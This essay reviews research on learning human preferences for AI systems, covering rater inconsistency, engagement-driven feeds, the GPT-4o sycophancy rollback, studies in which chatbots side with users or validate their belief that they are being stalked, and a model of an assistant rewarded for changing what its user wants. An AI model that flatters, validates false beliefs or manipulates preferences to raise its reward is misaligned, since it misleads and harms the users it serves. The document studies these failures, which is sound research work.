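The result weakens one argument for preferences as a target. Developers may want to serve people's actual preferences to avoid judging what is good for people. But to infer those preferences from behaviour, developers have to judge which choices were mistakes. That is a smaller judgement than deciding how someone should live, but it isn't neutral.

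### People who are still finding out

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people already know what they like. Its example is a film viewer who tries many genres before she settles on thrillers. A recommender that treats her early choices as considered ones will misjudge her tastes, so the paper examines what an observer can infer about her preferences while she is still learning them.

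What an observer can infer from a person's choices depends on how she learns. Suppose we know only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss from not having picked the best option all along shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much she values each option. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers, for example, may find comedies nearly as good or may hate them.

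The observer can learn more if the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. The frequencies of her choices then reveal the utilities themselves, up to a constant. However, the proof assumes that β is known and fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much an observer can learn under a given assumption about the chooser, but that assumption doesn't come from the choices themselves.

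An alternative is to estimate people's errors and preferences together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on language models that play games under assigned personas, so the researchers know which preferences each model was meant to have. Fitting errors and preferences together predicted new decisions better than fitting only the preferences, or than keeping the intended preferences and fitting only the errors. This is a good reason to model errors, but better prediction can't remove the sign problem, because an explanation with both signs flipped would predict every decision equally well.

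### When the wording changes the answer

All of these methods assume that a person's utilities stay the same however someone asks about them. But more people choose a medical treatment when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people's expressed preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Some people choose A over B and then rate B higher.

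A researcher could treat "90% survive" and "10% die" as different options with different utilities, but then a system could satisfy a patient's preferences better just by rewording the leaflet. The researcher could instead treat the wording as a source of error. That requires deciding which wording reveals what the patient really wants, and it isn't obvious that either does.

The same thing happens in the data developers use for alignment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye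 West is a good role model.

These two raters seem to have different problems. The person rating the greeting probably had no view about it, so the rating was what survey researchers call a non-attitude. The person rating the Kanye answer may have sincerely found it balanced on one day and evasive on another. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They treat constructed preferences as weak evidence of what someone values, and non-attitudes as no evidence.

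A Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a rater who has no opinion and clicks at random from one who thinks the two answers are equally good, because it fits equal scores in both cases. Random clicks also make the model underestimate real differences. If half the raters click at random and the others prefer answer A 80% of the time, A still ranks higher, but it wins only 65% of comparisons, and the estimated gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

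Errors that lean in one direction are worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues think they have found some. They compared ratings for three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The prompts in each pair differ in wording but not in meaning. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Raters who were more consistent overall rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

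I don't think this shows that the inconsistent raters were wrong. A person who gives every prompt 100 is consistent, and anyone who rates most prompts near the top of the scale has little room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove people who find some prompts harmless or hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Their finding that people contradict themselves is better supported, although it comes from only two datasets. They chose those two because most others contain too few repeated ratings to test.

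### Welfare without a hidden rational self

Economists who want to respect people's choices have the same problem when those choices conflict. Suppose the woman at the counter takes the doughnut or the salad, whichever is nearer the till, and never takes the boiled egg if either is there. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a criterion. Roughly, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. So the doughnut and the salad are both unambiguously better than the egg, but neither is unambiguously better than the other.

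This criterion is attractive because it never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel also show that, under weak assumptions, it can't rank A over B, B over C and C over A. But it often leaves options unranked. If she picks the doughnut on 80% of days and the salad on the rest, the Boltzmann rule gives a precise utility gap, but Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither above the other.

Other economists treat inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person is a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them. But if we removed every error of reasoning from the woman at the counter, there might still be no fact about which lunch she would take, because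 she may like both and notice whichever is closer.

This objection doesn't seem to apply to the criterion in its basic form. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an article on the same approach, points out that the criterion defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without assumptions about hidden objectives. It doesn't require the woman to have a true preference between the doughnut and the salad. But Bernheim and Rangel also let analysts discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options, which allows the criterion to rank more options. The more of these choices an analyst discards, the closer the method comes to purification, and the more the objection applies.

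*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing reasoning well from having coherent attitudes. On this view, purified preferences are a coherent version of what the person already wants. This answers the objection that purification rests on bad psychology, since it doesn't require a perfect reasoner hidden inside her. But there is usually more than one way to make someone's preferences coherent. The woman could always take the doughnut or always take the salad, and coherence alone doesn't favour either.

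An AI system sometimes shouldn't fill in a person's missing ranking. If her choices depend on which option comes first, a system that arranges the options is making the choice for her, even if it has studied her past behaviour carefully.

### Promises and last apples

Even perfectly consistent choices may not show what a person wants. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If you help someone who is being tortured partly because their suffering upsets you, you act from sympathy. If you help because you think torture is wrong, even though you would be better off staying out of it, you act from commitment. When people act from commitment, their choices are not a reliable guide to what is good for them.

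Suppose a nurse dreads working on Christmas Eve but does it because she promised a colleague she would. A scheduling assistant that learns from her behaviour might infer that she likes working on Christmas Eve and book her again the next year.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that she preferred to keep her promise. That's true in a sense, but the assistant has to represent promises, and the usual methods do this badly. They score each moment and add up the scores. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, this only works if the description of each moment includes everything relevant from the past. We could let utilities depend on whole histories instead. But without further limits, one function that fits her behaviour gives a utility of 1 to exactly what she did, which doesn't help predict what she will do next.

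In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. His odds of taking a particular apple rather than nothing depend on whether there is another apple in the bowl, which the Boltzmann rule doesn't allow. He cares about what taking the apple would mean, and that changes when it is the last one.

### Options that people cannot rank

The Boltzmann rule also can't represent options that people can't rank, like the poor democracy and the secure but unfree country, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

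Treating such options as equally good can lead the rule to make wrong predictions. Suppose the nurse is torn between her job and a teaching post, and would pick each half the time if we could ask her many times. The rule gives them equal utility. If the teaching post paid £1,000 more, she would pick it over the original teaching post 99% of the time. The rule implies that she would also pick it over nursing 99% of the time, because the odds multiply (99 to 1, times 1 to 1). But she may well be as torn as before, since £1,000 doesn't resolve what she finds hard about the decision. We could make the rule fit by giving each pair of options its own β, but then β would no longer describe how carefully she chooses.

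*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead represents a person by several utilities. Two options can remain unranked if each scores higher on a different utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind and cite experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps. The drawback is that the system no longer always has a best option to pick. That seems right in the nurse's case, because a system that had a best option would have made a decision about her career that she hasn't made herself.

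### Good answers and wanted answers

The raters who supply data for RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is a good example of its kind, so they may not be expressing any want. For example, a rater can think a eulogy is excellent without wanting a eulogy.

What raters are judging depends on their instructions and on who is chosen to rate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: raters might extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, give independent evidence about something such as harmfulness, or have some authority to decide how the system should behave. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 with RLHF used raters in the first way. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let raters interpret "helpful"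 and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.

Coyne argues that vague instructions mix these roles together. A rater asked to make sure answers are helpful, truthful and harmless can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own. Repeating the question won't always expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be as consistent as one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

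Because raters judge answers by a standard, a developer can learn to produce good resignation emails without knowing much about the nurse. A stranger can tell whether an email is clear and polite without knowing whether she should resign. But the developer can't then treat the score as a measure of what she wants. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so if we added 100 to the score of every resignation email, the model would fit the raters' choices exactly as well as before. The comparisons can show which email is better, but not whether any email would be better for her than a night's sleep.

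## How short-term approval departs from long-term aims

Most companies measure how people respond to a product before they have had time to reflect. A video site can record how long someone watched, and a chatbot company can count thumbs-ups. Neither measure shows what the person would otherwise have done with the evening, or what she thinks of it a week later. A company that optimises these measures assumes that people stay with what is good for them and approve of what helps them. This is often true, but where it isn't, better optimisation makes the product worse for its users.

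### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) asks whether a party host should refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, even while reaching for another chip. The host can't tell which from how much the guest eats. If the bowl held salad instead, refilling it would probably be fine.

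The same mistake can be large online. Suppose a woman scrolling through a feed continues after each item with probability *c*, so she sees 1/(1 − *c*) items on average. A redesign raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.9, and she now sees an average of 10 items instead of 2. But on reflection she valued the old items at 1 each and values the new ones at only 0.5, and the time each item takes is worth 0.7 to her. The average value of her visit, after subtracting her time, falls from 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 to 10 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −2, so she would be better off not opening the app.

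To explain why she carries on anyway, Kleinberg and colleagues model her as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while system 2 thinks ahead. (The names are for convenience, and the model doesn't rely on the psychological theory behind them.) Each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Her time is worth *W* per item throughout.

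She therefore sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average while system 2 is interested, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she stays until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs her *W*. The expected value of opening the app is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, raising *p* has the following effects.

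| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she sees on average | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

As moreishness increases, use climbs steadily and then stops altogether, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and can foresee what will happen if the user does. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit. They think this explains why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

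Suppose instead that the company leaves *p* at 0 and makes content that holds system 2's interest for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.9. She again sees 10 items, but this time they are worth 10 to her. A company that looks only at average session length can't tell this case from the one in which she gains nothing. Nor could a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder her feed, because the plug-in could use only her behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem would remain even if nobody were trying to make money from her attention.

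Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping items may also be better. If *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, her net value rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0 when *p* is about 0.9 and she is seeing nearly 14 items. A company could therefore do her some good by increasing engagement a little, but maximising it would remove all of that benefit.

The model treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening online could reject it, but any method needs an assumption of this kind to call a choice a mistake. There is some evidence for it in experiments cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people who stayed off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.

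### What Twitter users said they wanted

If the model is right, asking people what they want should give a different answer from watching what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter, before it became X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The site ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger for two minutes.

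In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the top ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

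Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users wanted these political tweets less than the ones in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

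That gap is confined to politics. Across tweets of all kinds, users slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the audit is poor evidence that engagement ranking served people badly in general. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. The audit sampled each feed at a single moment, so it doesn't show whether such feeds have a lasting effect. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about their political opponents.

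A third feed contained the ten tweets that each user most wanted out of the twenty or so collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

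This analysis was exploratory, and twenty tweets is a small pool, especially when an engagement algorithm has picked half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained any. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between tweets that a user wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones. The resulting feed contained much less hostility than the other feeds and no more tweets from the user's own side. This fix is promising, but the preference for civility came from the researchers, because users had rated the tied tweets the same.

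The result also complicates the two-system model. If people liked agreement only on impulse, they would have wanted less of it when asked to stop and judge. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference, in which case slower, more thoughtful ratings won't remove it.

### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot can agree with a user more directly than a feed can. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

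OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

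The tests before launch relied on approval too. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, although its Model Spec discourages it. The company gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' unease and launched the model.

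The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This is good evidence that approval can fail as a test, because the people who tried the model before launch didn't object to its sycophancy, whatever the cause. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account doesn't describe retraining the model without that data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, though it says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. People's reactions were still of some use, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it noticed the problem. Those reactions may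 have been more informative once many more people had used the model.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns like those its testers raised, even when the metrics look good. It will therefore sometimes overrule what its users appear to prefer.

### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI's account describes the model's behavior but not its effects on users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models side with users and how this affects those users.

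Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Some of the prompts were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but in 51% of cases the models affirmed what the writer had done. They did the same for 47% of statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Results may differ for newer models.

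The findings about effects on people are less likely to become outdated. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't.

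People who talked to the agreeable model about their own conflict rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other model. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

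The agreeable answers made participants less willing to apologise, but participants rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to come back to it. If a developer trained a reward model on these ratings, it would give the agreeable answers higher scores.

The participants often described the agreeable model as objective, fair or honest, so they don't seem to have seen this as a guilty pleasure, like the chips. Cheng and colleagues told some of them that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

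Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Most of the results also concern what people said they would do. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeable advice.

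It is also unclear whether all the participants were in the wrong. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, although they have their own norms. In the live chats, people described their own conflicts, and some may have had nothing to apologise for.

### What Claude users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often something similar happens in ordinary use, based on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead researchers were at Anthropic, so this is largely a company's study of its own product.

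The researchers say that a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it moves her towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these effects. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion, a user might ask it for a moral verdict on her partner, or she might let it script her side of a relationship.

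There were too many private conversations for people to read, 1.5 million in all, so language models classified them. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

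Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for the other two kinds were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

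When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude tended to agree with what they had already said and seldom made things up. In one group of conversations, it told users they were right to think that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Users who handed over their decisions had usually asked for instructions. Some had Claude write dozens of romantic messages, with advice on how many hours to wait before sending each.

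The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, across topics and for all three kinds of distortion.

When the transcript showed that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below average if users had acted on distorted value judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their values. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average when users had come to hold false beliefs.

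The low ratings partly result from the method, so they may not show that users approve at first and regret it once the consequences arrive. The classifier recognised harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who say in a chat that they regret following its advice are unlikely to give that chat a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues give the same explanation. They also found no conversations of the value-judgement kind in the main sample of 1.5 million, so the low approval for that group may rest on few cases.

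The high ratings are also hard to interpret. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the first half and ignored the rest. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated an answer that pushed back, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The data are therefore better evidence that users don't mark these conversations down than that users prefer them to the alternatives. The share of flagged conversations in the rated sample also rose over the year, especially after May 2025, but a change in who left ratings could explain the rise.

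A further experiment tested what training might do with such preferences. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to draw them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and one of Anthropic's reward models picked the best answer from larger and larger sets of these. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as the sets grew, which suggests that the reward model did not strongly favour or disfavour them.

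Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it didn't show the bias toward sycophancy seen in users' thumbs-ups. That would fit OpenAI's account, in which a broader reward signal limited sycophancy until the company weakened that signal's influence. But the prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy. Also, a reward model that scores sycophantic answers the same as others won't train a model to stop giving them.

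### People who want to defer

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may give these conversations high ratings because they want to defer. Deferring isn't necessarily a loss. Patients defer to doctors, and someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't been disempowered in their sense. A user who asks for a ready-made message may dislike writing and be glad to have it done. Sugden's defence of consumer sovereignty supports a similar reply to the two-system model. If a woman regards both her late-night scrolling and her regret the next morning as her own, she hasn't asked anyone to favour the regret over the scrolling.

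This reply works well when people know what they are getting, but less well when their approval depends on a mistake. A man who sends a message he knows Claude wrote has delegated a task. The participants who called the agreeable model objective thought they were getting candour, so they hadn't chosen flattery over it. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a quarrel with her sister and is pleased to hear that she was right. She might think much less of the advice if she learned that the assistant would probably have told her sister the same thing.

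A developer doesn't have to treat every high rating for agreement as an error. Telling users how readily a model agrees with people would help separate those who want agreement from those who want advice. Sharma and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of research, so that people can give informed consent to the assistant they use.

### Asking again later

Another reply is to accept that immediate approval is a poor guide and ask people later, or ask them better questions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically.

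Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, show how combining two flawed signals, choices and ratings, might produce a better one. In their model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. Both affect people's choices and ratings, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment matters more in ratings than in choices, because rating usually takes more reflection than clicking.

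Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a clip of a celebrity argument scores 3 and 9. If a viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7 when choosing, the documentary gets 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 and the clip gets 7.2, so she watches the clip. If she gives enrichment a weight of 0.8 and temptation 0.2 when rating, the documentary gets 6.8 and the clip 4.2, so she rates the documentary higher. The size of the disagreement between her clicks and her ratings helps to separate enrichment from temptation.

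A recommender can't just suggest whatever is most enriching, because people may not watch it. One of the three researchers in Anwar and colleagues' team once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Their recommender therefore considers whether a person will actually watch something and what she would do otherwise. For a student who should be revising, the best recommendation may be nothing. Anwar and colleagues report that this approach did better than trusting people's choices or recommending by enrichment alone, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. But old film ratings can't show whether the viewers would have been better off.

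The method would be harder to use for an assistant because a user usually gets one answer and rates it, so there is often no choice to compare with the rating. The method can handle ratings that partly reflect temptation, but it has to assume that people really want whatever they weigh more heavily on reflection. If people also value agreement when they reflect, as the Twitter audit suggests they may, the method would count agreement as enrichment.

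Return visits are another possible signal of long-term satisfaction, and some researchers have used them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to come back, so a return shows that the user expects the visit to be worth more than staying away. It doesn't show how much more, and a platform that maximises use leaves the user only just willing to return. Return visits wouldn't help with sycophancy either, since Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable answers made people more inclined to come back.

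Researchers can also ask people again after some time has passed. The closest evidence cited here that later ratings would differ from immediate ones is the regret that Sharma and colleagues found, which suggests that a follow-up question would catch some of the messages people wish they hadn't sent. Another option is to measure outcomes directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found any discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being. Participants in one trial had readily followed the AI's personal advice. But trials like these are slow and can't score millions of separate answers.

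A later rating is also harder to learn from. If a user says in June that she regrets leaving her job in March, the developer has to work out which of a hundred earlier answers contributed to her decision, and whether she would have left anyway. The survey also goes only to the user. If she followed advice not to apologise to her sister, her sister's view of that advice won't appear in the data, however long the developer waits.

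Waiting before asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't help if they never discover the mistake, either. Among the users who acted on false beliefs Claude had validated, some lost money or ended relationships, and most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. If an assistant persuades a man that his family is spying on him, he may still be grateful a year later and say in a survey that he is satisfied.

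## How AI systems change the preferences they serve

An AI system can change what its users want as well as what they believe. If a developer scores a system on how satisfied its users are, the system can score well either by giving them what they want or by getting them to want something easier to supply.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she orders in future. The assistant's training rewards it for her later satisfaction. Soothing her worries satisfies her more than months of encouragement to eat well, so the training favours soothing. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

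The assistant has caused a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from interacting with a system. Better surveys wouldn't detect it, because by then Alice's ratings accurately report what she wants. A developer who aims at "Alice's preferences" now has at least two conflicting targets, what she wanted before the shift and what she wants after it.

### A model in which preferences can change

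Engineers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward, and the reward function stays the same throughout the task.

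Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward MDP has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states a person could be in, and θ is one of them. A cognitive state includes everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs, moods and preferences. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward a person in cognitive state θ would assign to taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change how she judges later actions.

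In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. Here, the best policy may depend on which of the person's cognitive states is used to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The developer then has to choose which state to use to evaluate policies.

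### Ten periods of news or outrage

Suppose a feed shows a reader either news or outrage in each of ten periods. At first she values news at 1 and outrage at 0. After two periods of outrage, she permanently values outrage at 3, while still valuing news at 1. In the model, *s* counts the periods of outrage she has seen, and θ switches when *s* reaches two.

| Preferences that do the judging | Always news | Always outrage |
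|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 10 | 2 × 0 + 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Her initial ones | 10 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| Her final ones | 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

By her preferences at the time, outrage scores 14 points higher. Starting with news would lower the total, because each opening period of news adds 1 point but replaces a later period worth 3. A learning algorithm can find this policy without any concept of a preference, as long as it tries outrage for long enough for the score to rise. The company could then truthfully say that its readers enjoy the feed three times as much as they used to.

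With some simplification, Carroll and colleagues match these ways of scoring to existing methods. A recommender that learns from clicks uses the preferences people have when they click. RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after they have read it and been affected by it. Training a reward model once and then optimising a chatbot against it over long conversations is closest to using initial preferences.

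### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table applies them to the reader.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | What it picks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her preferences in each period | Outrage | Rewards changing her |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Outrage | Ignores all her earlier objections |
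| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | News | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | News, if she would not have changed | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences in each period, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | News | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
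| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, one period ahead | News, but outrage if she has already changed | Makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Requires the designer to judge what she should want |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could reach | Either | Often permits only inaction |

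"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" proposes ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved by the standard of one set of preferences without becoming worse by the standard of another.

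This rule can allow the outrage feed, even though it sounds cautious. If doing nothing is worth 0, always showing outrage scores 0 by the reader's initial preferences and 30 by her later ones, so it is no worse than inaction by either set. If she would otherwise read a newspaper worth 1 per period, inaction scores 10 by both sets. Always showing outrage then fails by her initial preferences, and only showing news in all ten periods would pass. The result therefore depends on what "no system" means, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to specify in practice.

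They worry more that ParetoUD is too strict. In another of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Exposing him to conspiracies scores -100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Only leaving him alone satisfies ParetoUD. That seems right for Bob, but *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases too. An assistant limited to actions that every possible version of its user would accept won't be much use to her.

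### Why initial preferences are not a safe default

Initial reward gives the answer most people would want in the news example. But suppose the system chooses music, and the listener values pop songs at 1 and string quartets at 0. After two periods of quartets, she values them at 3. The numbers are the same as in the news example, but many people would be glad that someone had played them quartets for those two periods. A system that uses her initial preferences scores every quartet at 0 and never plays one.

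Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, noting that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. A rule based only on the scores must therefore treat a new taste for outrage the same as a new taste for quartets. Distinguishing them requires information that the scores leave out, such as how the change came about or how the new taste affects the rest of a person's life.

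A user's initial preferences can also be the ones that need to change. In another example, a developer learns the preferences of Charlie, a therapy user, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises those preferences will encourage the unhealthy patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them.

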